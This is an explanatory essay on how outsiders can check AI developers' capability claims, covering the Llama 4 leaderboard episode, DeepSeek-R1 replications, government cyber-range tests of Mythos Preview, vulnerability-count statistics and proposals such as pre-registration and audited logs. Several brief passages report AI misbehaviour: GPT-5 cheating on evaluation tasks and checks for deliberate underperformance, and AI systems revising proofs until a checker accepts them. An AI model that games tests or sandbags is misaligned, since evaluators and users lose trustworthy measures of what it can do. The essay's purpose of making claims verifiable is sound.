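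LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the original score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

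Meta had partly disclosed this. The word "experimental" appeared in both the announcement and the model's name on the site, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised versions. The score was genuine in that voters did prefer that version's answers, but using it to advertise a model that had not earned it was misleading. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

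Meta had also privately tested many versions on LMArena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27, partly by asking the anonymous models who had trained them. Models sometimes answer that question wrongly, so the count may not be exact. Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good models each had a random error of about 10 points in their ratings, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. That is too small to explain a fall to 32nd place, so the tuning probably mattered more.

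### The A-Lab's new materials

Sometimes outsiders overturn a claim without repeating the experiment. In November 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as novel. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified each product from the pattern of X-rays it scattered.

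In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the published X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The predictions had assumed that each element in a compound has its own fixed positions. Leeman and colleagues argued that the automated analysis had missed disorder in about two thirds of the claimed successes, where different elements probably shared positions at random, making the product a disordered compound that chemists already knew.

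Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The reanalysis leaves that defence largely intact, since the robots did carry out the syntheses, but it undermines the claim that the products were new. Leeman and colleagues could make their case only because the A-Lab team had published the patterns as well as a list of successes.

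### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it said that a language model could learn to reason through trial and error alone, without worked examples written by people. It called the model trained this way R1-Zero.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program gives each one a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. Each answer's weight in training is (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two right answers out of eight, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer's weight is about +1.7 and each wrong one's is about −0.6.

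DeepSeek published its models, so outsiders could check the scores directly. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project ran smaller versions of R1 on 500 mathematics problems and got results close to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also described its method but didn't release the training data or the full training code, so outsiders had to rebuild the method to check it. Within days of the release, a group at Berkeley reported that a small model trained in a similar way for under $30 had learned to solve a number puzzle.

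A larger attempt shows how much the description had left out. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. DeepSeek had reported that the same model scored 47% on a difficult school mathematics contest after this kind of training. Their first version scored only 30%. After they changed several details of the training, it scored 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used. If they had stopped at 30%, they might have concluded that DeepSeek had exaggerated.

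These results support the claim that the method works, but many of the reproductions used Qwen models, which are unusual. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other families of models did not respond this way. Some of the improvement in the Qwen reproductions may therefore have come from bringing out skills the models already had. Repeating the method on several unrelated models is better evidence than repeating it many times on one.

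### British tests of Mythos Preview

Nobody could rerun Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in this way, because the company decided who could use the model. The most informative outside results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which designed its own tests. Outside testers often need a developer's permission to publish as well as to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, states that the company reviews and approves outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

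One of AISI's two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the hardest level, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI averaged five runs per model, each with up to 50 million tokens.

The other tests used simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

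Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network that comes first, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Three successes in ten attempts leave the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. A gap that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

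The version tested also matters when comparing competitors' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some people who saw little difference between the two companies' models were looking at tests of that earlier version, whereas Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one. Llama 4 had the opposite problem, because the public ranking used the more flattering version.

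AISI's ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no defenders, lack some common security tools, and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The tests also mostly measure attacks on systems, while Anthropic's claim of thousands of flaws is about finding them in source code. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI found no public benchmark for discovering flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models,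 so it relied on vulnerability counts and accounts from companies and maintainers. These included curl's maintainers, who had confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos Preview reported.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of Aisle describes trying to reproduce Mythos Preview's results by giving small, cheap models the code behind two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of reasoning in a single reply and another model got most of it, but Qwen3 32B called the code "robust".

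The test became popular with sceptics. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted it. But Fort's models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. For FreeBSD, they received only the faulty function and were told that it handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length of part of that data. The flaw was that the function copied this data without checking that it would fit. Some prompts also contained hints, such as to consider "wraparound behavior", the arithmetic error behind the OpenBSD flaw. Mythos Preview started with the whole program and no such hints.

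Fort replies that a good harness would narrow the search in the same way, and Anthropic's harness did rank files before searching them. His point is fair for the isolated code, but a harness cannot supply a hint about a flaw that nobody has found yet. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully automatic search.

A model that called every function faulty would also have scored eight out of eight. After a critic, Chase Brower, said that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code, Fort tested this more widely. Six models each examined the faulty and the corrected code three times. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* called this "terrible specificity".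 At that rate, a search of 1,000 functions with one real flaw would produce about 666 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code may be lower, since the corrected function looks almost the same as the faulty one.

GPT-OSS-120b's results are the best evidence for Fort's position, because it was right in all six FreeBSD runs and also solved the OpenBSD problem. But it failed a simple exercise about a short Java program that some smaller models passed. Fort takes such reversals as a sign that no single model is best at security work. They also mean a user would not have known in advance which model to trust.

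Fort's models came less close to matching Anthropic's claims about building attacks. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send only about 304 bytes at a time, too few for Mythos Preview's attack, so Mythos Preview split it over 15 requests. None of Fort's models suggested this, even when he described the problem to them. Several proposed other solutions, but he did not run them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that neither Fort's test nor a second outside attempt rules out an advantage for Mythos in building working attacks.

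Fort founded Aisle, which competes with Anthropic in finding bugs, so he has an obvious interest in the outcome. The company later published a comparison of its own discoveries with Anthropic's, titled *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. But Fort published the full prompts and replies, and added the unfavourable results on the corrected code within two days of Anthropic's announcement, so readers can judge the experiment without relying on his summary. It shows that several cheap models can recognise these flaws when pointed to the right place. To show that the models could have found the flaws themselves, he would need to give them all of OpenBSD's network code and a budget of about $20,000, as Anthropic did.

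### Reported scores and independent ones

Developers and outsiders rarely publish scores for the same model on the same test under the same rules. Epoch AI's list of benchmarks lets readers compare some of Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview with AISI's.

| Test | Reported by | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-Bench (flaws in cryptocurrency programs) | Anthropic | At least one success in eight tries | 100% |
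| CyScenarioBench (complete simulated attacks) | Anthropic | Share of runs completed | 29.2% |
| Expert capture-the-flag challenges | AISI | Average success per try | 73% |
| The Last Ones, earlier version | AISI | Share of runs completed | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, newer version | AISI | Share of runs completed | 6 of 10 |

The 100% is not comparable with the other figures. A model that succeeds in 30% of its tries at a task will succeed at least once in eight tries 94% of the time. Thieves exploited the SCONE-Bench flaws between 2020 and 2025, so the model's training data may also have described some of them. CyScenarioBench is the closest match to AISI's ranges, and its 29.2% is almost the same as three in ten. The agreement is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's reporting, but the tests may differ in difficulty, so part of it could be luck.

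OpenAI scores some tests more leniently. On its own cyber ranges, it counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of AISI's ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, it would have a 99.7% chance of passing that range under OpenAI's rule, so one report could correctly list the result as 30% and another as a pass.

The amount of computation can affect results as much as the scoring. To compare models over several years, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task on its shorter tests and gives it only a simple harness. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI says results under the limit understate what current models can do.

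In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10% for the released version of o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different selection of the problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score therefore did not show that OpenAI's was false, though it was the better guide for customers.

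### Academic tests of older models

Academic studies can appear to refute a developer's claim when they actually tested a weaker model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common this is. They found 18,574 papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models, and could place the models from 12,668 of them on Epoch AI's capability index. The index combines many benchmark scores and gives GPT-5 a value of 150.

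The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. This is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested model and the best available one grew by about four points a year.

Some of that gap comes from how Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave a test date, so they had to infer most of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. Authors who report dates may also be more careful to use recent models, so the true figure could lie between the two. In both groups, the typical paper tested a model behind the best available.

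Papers also leave out settings that affect the result. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often turn this off. Of the full papers about such models, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Small handicaps add up. If nine choices each reduce a model's performance by 10%, and their effects are independent, the model keeps only 39% of its original performance. Gringras and Salahshoor note that real settings interact, and that a strong one can partly make up for a weak one.

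In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor give the invented example of a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, fails at medical diagnosis without web search or other tools. The researchers write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails". The study may be sound, but it is barely relevant to a developer's claim about a model released two years later.

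The audit does not show that such conclusions are wrong, because a newer model might fail in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies and left that work to others.

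## How much should these records change a reader's mind?

Few of the records described so far prove or disprove a claim outright, so a reader has to decide how far each one should shift their opinion. A good way to decide is to ask how much more likely the record would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Statisticians call the answer a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains the rule for using it:

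odds after the record = odds before the record × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the record is irrelevant.

The same record can have very different ratios for different claims in an announcement. A CVE record, for example, has a high ratio for the claim that a flaw is real but a much lower one for the claim that an AI system found it without help.

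### A hypothetical example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer announces that its model can find severe flaws in well-tested programs without human help. A reader believes that roughly one in five such claims is true, so the odds are 1 to 4. The maintainers of a well-tested program then publish a CVE record for a severe flaw and credit the model. The reader judges that such a record would have a 60% chance of appearing if the claim were true and a 15% chance if it were false, for instance because engineers had guided the search. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.15 = 4, so the odds become 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance that the claim is true.

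The starting odds matter too. The same record would move one reader from 50% to 80% and another from 1% to about 4%. Past results are a better guide to the starting odds than a general opinion of AI, but they vary widely. *SoK*, a review of AI bug-finding by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), reports that the share of vulnerability reports that proved valid ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL.

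Suppose an outside laboratory then runs the model with its own staff and publishes a similar discovery. This second record might also have a ratio of 4, which would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the two records are independent, meaning that once the reader knows whether the claim is true, the first record makes the second no more likely.

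A security company's notice would fail this test if it was copied from the CVE record. Once the record exists, the copy is just as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader at 50% should stay there.

Many pairs of records fall between these extremes. Suppose the second record is for another flaw reported by the same engineers. If they secretly guided the first search, they probably guided the second too. Given the first record, the second might have a 75% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. That ratio of 1.5 raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 60% instead of 80%.

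### From reviewed findings to all findings

A high confirmation rate can also mislead if the reviewed findings are not typical. On 2 November Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not apply to the rest, because the firms prioritize critical and high-severity findings.

Nobody had reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. If none of them is real, the total number of real candidates is 6,009, and if all of them are, it is 37,599. The data alone allow a true rate anywhere from 15.8% to 99.0%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unreviewed candidates.

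Some evidence suggests that the two groups differ. Lbath and colleagues calculated that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports a firm had reviewed, but only 5% of those Anthropic had sent directly. These fix rates don't measure how many reports were real, because the ones sent directly may be newer or less severe.

Anthropic made an assumption of this kind in May. Its model had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were that severe. Anthropic applied the same rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws. Without the assumption, the number of severe flaws could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

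A random sample would remove the need to assume. Suppose someone outside Anthropic drew 400 candidates by lottery from the full list, and independent reviewers confirmed 376 of them, or 94%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share confirmed and n is the number sampled. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/400) = 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points. The estimate for the whole list would be about 35,700 real findings, give or take 900. A more elaborate formula in NIST's statistics handbook, which is more accurate for shares close to 0% or 100%, gives a range of 91.2% to 95.9%.

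The sample would be just as useful if it showed a low confirmation rate. If reviewers confirmed only half of the 400 candidates, the margin of error would be 4.9 points, still far narrower than the range the current data allow. The sample would also require only about a sixteenth as many reviews as the firms have already done. But the reviewers would need to reach a verdict on every candidate drawn. If they reached none on 40 of the 400, those cases alone would make the rate uncertain by ten points.

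### When a missing record counts against a claim

A missing record is only weak evidence against a claim until the record should have appeared. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a true claim has a 5% chance of producing a public record within a month and a false one has a 1% chance. The chances of finding no record after a month are then 95% and 99%, a ratio of 0.96, so a reader has learned almost nothing. If the chances of a record rise to 90% and 20% by the time it is due, the chances of finding none are 10% and 80%. That ratio is one eighth, which is substantial evidence against the claim.

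Sometimes the developer's own policy sets the due date. The ten overdue findings that Garrity counted in June were therefore a fair reason to question whether Anthropic was keeping to its schedule, but the 168 not yet due were not.

When timing depends on maintainers, past delays are the best guide. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome's developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. At the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers, the median for fixed cases has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (2024) found a median of 267 days for the standard version of Python. Six months without a fix is unusual for Chrome but normal for Python.

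The lack of a fix is stronger evidence against a reported flaw when a project usually fixes bugs quickly. Lbath and colleagues report fix rates for two of Google's automatic testing services. Within 90 days, developers fixed 71% of the bugs from OSS-Fuzz, which is built into projects' own workflows, but only 26% of those from syzbot, which sends large numbers of reports to maintainers of operating-system kernels. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a reported flaw is real, and that maintainers never "fix" a false report. If 90 days pass without a fix, the reader's confidence should fall to 72% for a project with the OSS-Fuzz fix rate, but only to 87% for one with the syzbot rate.

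A reader must also be able to tell which records involve AI. Lbath and colleagues report that only 2.4% to 2.8% of CVE records in each quarter of 2026 named an AI system as the finder. Most records name no tool, so the lack of an AI credit is weak evidence that no AI was involved.

### Following one month's reports

Recent reports lower the share fixed in a running total like the one on Anthropic's dashboard, because maintainers have had less time to fix them. The share can even fall while maintainers work as fast as ever. Suppose a developer sends 200 reports at the start of June, 400 at the start of July and 800 at the start of August. Maintainers always fix 10% of each batch within one month, 30% within two and 50% within three, and never fix the rest. At the end of August they have fixed 300 of 1,400, or 21%. If the developer then sends 5,000 reports at the start of September, the share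 falls to 16% by the end of that month.

A better method is to take all the findings reported in one month, keep that list unchanged, and record how many have been fixed after 30, 60 and 90 days. A reader can then compare June's reports with July's at the same age. Findings that the developer later withdraws should stay on the list as a separate outcome, because removing them would make the share fixed look higher.

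Readers who have saved copies of Anthropic's ledger can do this approximately. For example, the entries that first appeared as "disclosed" between the October and November updates form one group. The dates in the ledger are less useful here. Garrity found that Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk, so an entry's stated reveal date could differ from the day the details appeared.

Average repair times can mislead in a similar way. In May Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs found by its model took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported by then, so the average left out every bug that was taking longer. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, includes unfixed bugs by treating the time each has lasted so far as a minimum. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) used this method and found a median of 34 days to create a patch.

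The same problem arises in the review by Lbath and colleagues, which groups syzbot's 26% with the 25% for Anthropic's firm-reviewed reports. Syzbot's figure allows every report 90 days, while Anthropic's is a running total that includes recent reports, so the similar percentages do not show that maintainers treat the two sets of reports alike.

### Failures that nobody reports

On 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon about the "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results". A person or company whose AI makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to report it, and such reports rarely spread as widely as successes. Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for building a database that records both. Its data suggested that the true success rate on Erdős problems was only one or two percent, with most successes on the easier problems.

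Tao also acknowledged the successes. In the same period, he called a GPT-5.2 Pro proof of Problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. He noted that with more than 600 problems open, even a low success rate gives an impressive number of solutions.

By the same arithmetic, one announced success can be weak evidence of a high success rate. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 600 problems, and the results are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of solving at least one. A model with a 10% success rate is almost certain to do so too. News of one solved problem therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 between these two possibilities. Readers could easily distinguish them by the total number solved, about six for the first model and 60 for the second, but only if the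 developer disclosed how many problems it tried, as OpenAI did for its October manuscripts.

Tao returned to the subject in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He reduces claims about AI in mathematics to a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. People who seem to disagree about AI may be filling in the blanks differently. He also observes that most public evidence leaves out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help.

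Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark shows how much the count depends on the rules. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems with a single attempt at each, at about $10,000 per solution. After extra attempts, some costing more than the original $300 limit, they reported that 63 conjectures remained open, so the total solved had risen to five. The same model could accurately be described as having "solved 3% of the problems" or "solved five important open problems".

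Choosing problems at random also protects against selective reporting. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 200 recent mathematics papers and took one open conjecture from each. Over three rounds, OpenAI's models proposed proofs for 55 of the conjectures and counterexamples to 70, or 62.5% in total, with a margin of error of about 6.7 percentage points.

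The sample was random, but no experts checked the proposed solutions. Instead, a new copy of the same model reviewed each solution. Of these solutions, 84% passed, but the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the solver. Some counterexamples also relied on careless wording in the conjecture. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably never meant to cover. The study is good evidence that models can propose answers to many recent conjectures, but much weaker evidence that they can settle half of them.

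### When companies compete on a record

A record can become less informative once companies compete for it. Tao cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He expects AI to make the problem worse for two reasons. Generative AI tends to optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding gaps between a test and what the test is supposed to measure. The industry also has a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to quote.

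Competition lowers the likelihood ratio by making the record more common among companies whose claims are false. In the hypothetical example, the record had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim was true and 15% if it was false. If every company then hired people to obtain such records, those chances might rise to 90% and 60%. The ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5, even though every record would still be accurate.

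A record also loses value when more people can earn it honestly. Lbath and colleagues found that 10,326 different finders received credit in CVE records between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. A CVE credit is still good evidence that someone found a flaw, but it no longer shows that the finder is unusually skilled.

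The pressure can distort even a single result. Eigner and colleagues note that when the only test is whether Lean accepts a proof, an AI system keeps revising its translation until it passes, and may replace the author's argument. Software tests have the same weakness. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) cites a PVBench benchmark finding that more than 40% of patches that passed basic tests failed stricter ones.

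Some records are harder to game because the easiest way to do well is to have the capability. A company cannot change a hurricane's path, so it has to forecast better to improve its score at the National Hurricane Center. Tests that withhold the usual shortcuts can also help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes one proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a theorem prover must decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a famous result in number theory, from its elementary statement without outside data or theory.

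### Six kinds of record compared

The lags in this table are typical ranges, and individual cases can fall well outside them.

| Record | What it establishes | Usual lag | Main way to game it | Best countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The issuing organisation accepted that a flaw exists | One to nine months after the report | Collect minor flaws in neglected programs | Use maintainers' severity ratings and a list of every program searched |
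| Patch | Developers changed particular code | Weeks to nine months after the report | Credit the AI with work that people or other tools did | Publish the logs that link each fix to the system |
| Hash commitment | A document existed, unaltered, by a certain date | None for the hash; usually up to 135 days for the document | Seal many reports and open only the good ones | Account publicly for every hash by a deadline |
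| Lean certificate | A formal statement follows from its axioms | None to several weeks | Prove an easier statement | Have someone else write the statement first |
| Contest result | A system earned a score on particular problems | Hours if a computer marks the answers, weeks if referees do | Make many attempts and announce the best | Let the organisers run every system and publish every score |
| Replication | Outsiders got a similar result, or did not | Days for a public model, months or longer for a private one | Tune the model to a known test | Use new tasks and the version that customers receive |

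Combining records helps most when they could not all be wrong for the same reason. A patch and a CVE record for the same flaw often add little to each other, because the same maintainers usually produce both. A Lean certificate and a specialist's review make a stronger pair. Lean would catch a gap in a long proof that the specialist might miss, and the specialist can check whether the formal statement leaves out a condition such as "prime", which Lean cannot detect.

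## What could labs release to make their claims checkable?

The companies that made the claims already have much of the information missing from the cases so far. OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had tried when it announced ten mathematical results in August, but it gave that number for its October release. Companies could fill some gaps just by writing longer announcements. Chaudhury could directly verify only 21% of developers' claims, and two of the main reasons were ambiguous wording and incomplete test descriptions.

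### What to publish with a claim

| What to release | The doubt it removes |
|---|---|
| Exact wording of the claim, with its date and any corrections | What the evidence has to show |
| Model version | Whether customers get the model that earned the result |
| Prompts and harness | How much came from hints and tools |
| Number of attempts, including failures | Whether the successes are typical |
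| Cost | Whether the result depended on unusual spending |
| Human help | Whether the system worked alone |
| Raw outputs | Whether the summary is fair |
| Grading rules | What counted as a success |
| Dated list of public identifiers, such as CVE numbers and commits | Which public records belong to the claim |

The list of identifiers takes a developer very little work. If Anthropic had published one in April and kept it current, VulnCheck would not have had to search credit lines for the company's name.

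These items help only if they all describe the same thing. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that someone edits after it is approved. The evidence, the test run and the approval still belong to the old wording. Every document is genuine, but together they make the new wording look better supported than it is. Meta's Llama 4 score had a similar problem because voters rated one version and the public could download another. Naming the exact version in the sentence that makes the claim would prevent most such confusion.

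Grading rules can change a score greatly. In its only test of AI research skills, Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both scores can be accurate, but neither means much unless readers know how many attempts were allowed.

Raw outputs let outsiders apply a stricter standard than the developer did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks that uses automatic tests to check whether patches work. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, which the scores alone could not have shown.

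Human help is the hardest item to summarise. "Largely autonomous" could mean that an engineer restarted a crashed server or that a mathematician suggested the key idea. A log of who intervened, when, and what they typed lets readers judge how autonomous the work was.

### An invented announcement, before and after

Suppose a developer announces a model called Kestrel:

> Kestrel finds severe vulnerabilities in widely used software on its own, and maintainers confirm 90% of what we report.

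With the items in the table, the same announcement might read:

> From 1 to 14 March we ran Kestrel 2.1 once on each of 200 open-source programs. It wrote 120 vulnerability reports. Two of our engineers spent 90 hours checking them, discarded 70 and sent the other 50 to maintainers. By 1 June maintainers had confirmed 45, rejected two and not answered three. They rated six of the 45 high or critical severity. The runs cost $30,000, not counting the engineers' time. We attach the list of programs, our prompts and harness, our grading rules, the CVE number or commit for each fixed flaw, and all the reports except those on unfixed flaws, for which we give hashes.

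The 90% figure was correct, but it covered only the reports the engineers chose to send. Maintainers confirmed 37.5% of all the reports Kestrel wrote. They judged six flaws severe, so Kestrel found severe flaws in at most 3% of the programs. Each severe flaw cost $5,000 to find, or $6,500 if the engineers' time is worth $100 an hour. The phrase "on its own" was wrong, because people had removed more than half of the reports.

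The longer version could also help the developer. An outside programmer might find that ten of the 70 discarded reports were real, which would mean Kestrel was better than its makers thought.

Readers could look up the CVE numbers and rerun the harness, but they would still have to trust that the company had not quietly scanned the same 200 programs in February and that no third engineer had helped. To remove those doubts, the company would have to give someone else partial control of the test.

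### Fixing the test in advance

Registering a test in advance makes it harder for a developer to run many tests and announce only the best result. Before the test, the developer writes down the claim, the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the grading rules, and the result that would count as a failure. It deposits this plan with a registry it does not control, which records the date. The developer then runs the test and reports every outcome listed in the plan and any departures from it. Some scientific journals use a stronger form called a Registered Report, in which, before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees in principle to publish the study.

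If a developer registers twelve plans and reports on one, a public registry will show eleven plans without results. But a developer could still run a test in private and register it only after seeing a good result, and the registry would not reveal this. Using problems that did not exist before the registration date largely prevents this.

A third party can also write or commission the test questions and keep them and their answers off the developer's computers. Once the developer has fixed a model version, the third party tests it on the questions, marks its answers by rules published beforehand, and releases the score. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the test exposes the questions to the developer, so the third party must then retire them or rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. Readers must trust that the third party keeps its secrets and is independent of the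 developer, and that the model tested is the one named in the announcement.

### Audited samples and timed access

An auditor can check a large set of results by reading a random sample of the logs. The developer first freezes a numbered list of every run and publishes the list's hash. The auditor then picks entries using a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the next draw of a public lottery. The developer must hand over the complete logs for those entries by a deadline, and any log it cannot produce counts as a failure.

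A modest sample is enough to catch a common abuse. If people had secretly guided a share f of the runs, the chance that n randomly chosen logs include at least one of those runs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5% and n at 60, the chance is about 95%. The auditor still has to recognise the guidance in the log, so the logs must be genuine. The list must also be complete, because the auditor cannot draw a run that is not on it. The developer's computing bills offer a rough check on completeness. If the list accounts for a third of the computing the developer paid for, the auditor should ask about the rest.

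Timed access lets outsiders run their own tests on a model for a fixed period, often before its release. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview depended on such access. The results depend partly on what the company tells the testers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks. An outsider who sees only a model's final answers would miss much of this.

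The public may not be able to check what the testers found. METR has published a graph of the capabilities of several Anthropic models, some under labels such as "Model 2". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with different trend lines and found that the points fitted a one-off jump combined with faster progress afterwards. But according to dprkay, METR "weren't allowed to share almost any of the relevant data", so readers could not check the points behind either set of trend lines.

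### Signed results from secure hardware

A company may refuse to share its model with an auditor, who may also refuse to share the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they load the model and the test into a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
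2. The sealed environment starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip measures the software and signs the measurement, together with the key, using a secret that nobody can extract from it.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with the published software. If both are right, the developer encrypts its model with the new key, the auditor does the same with the test, and they send them in.
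4. The test runs on the model inside a sandbox and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the data to that result. The statement goes into a public log.
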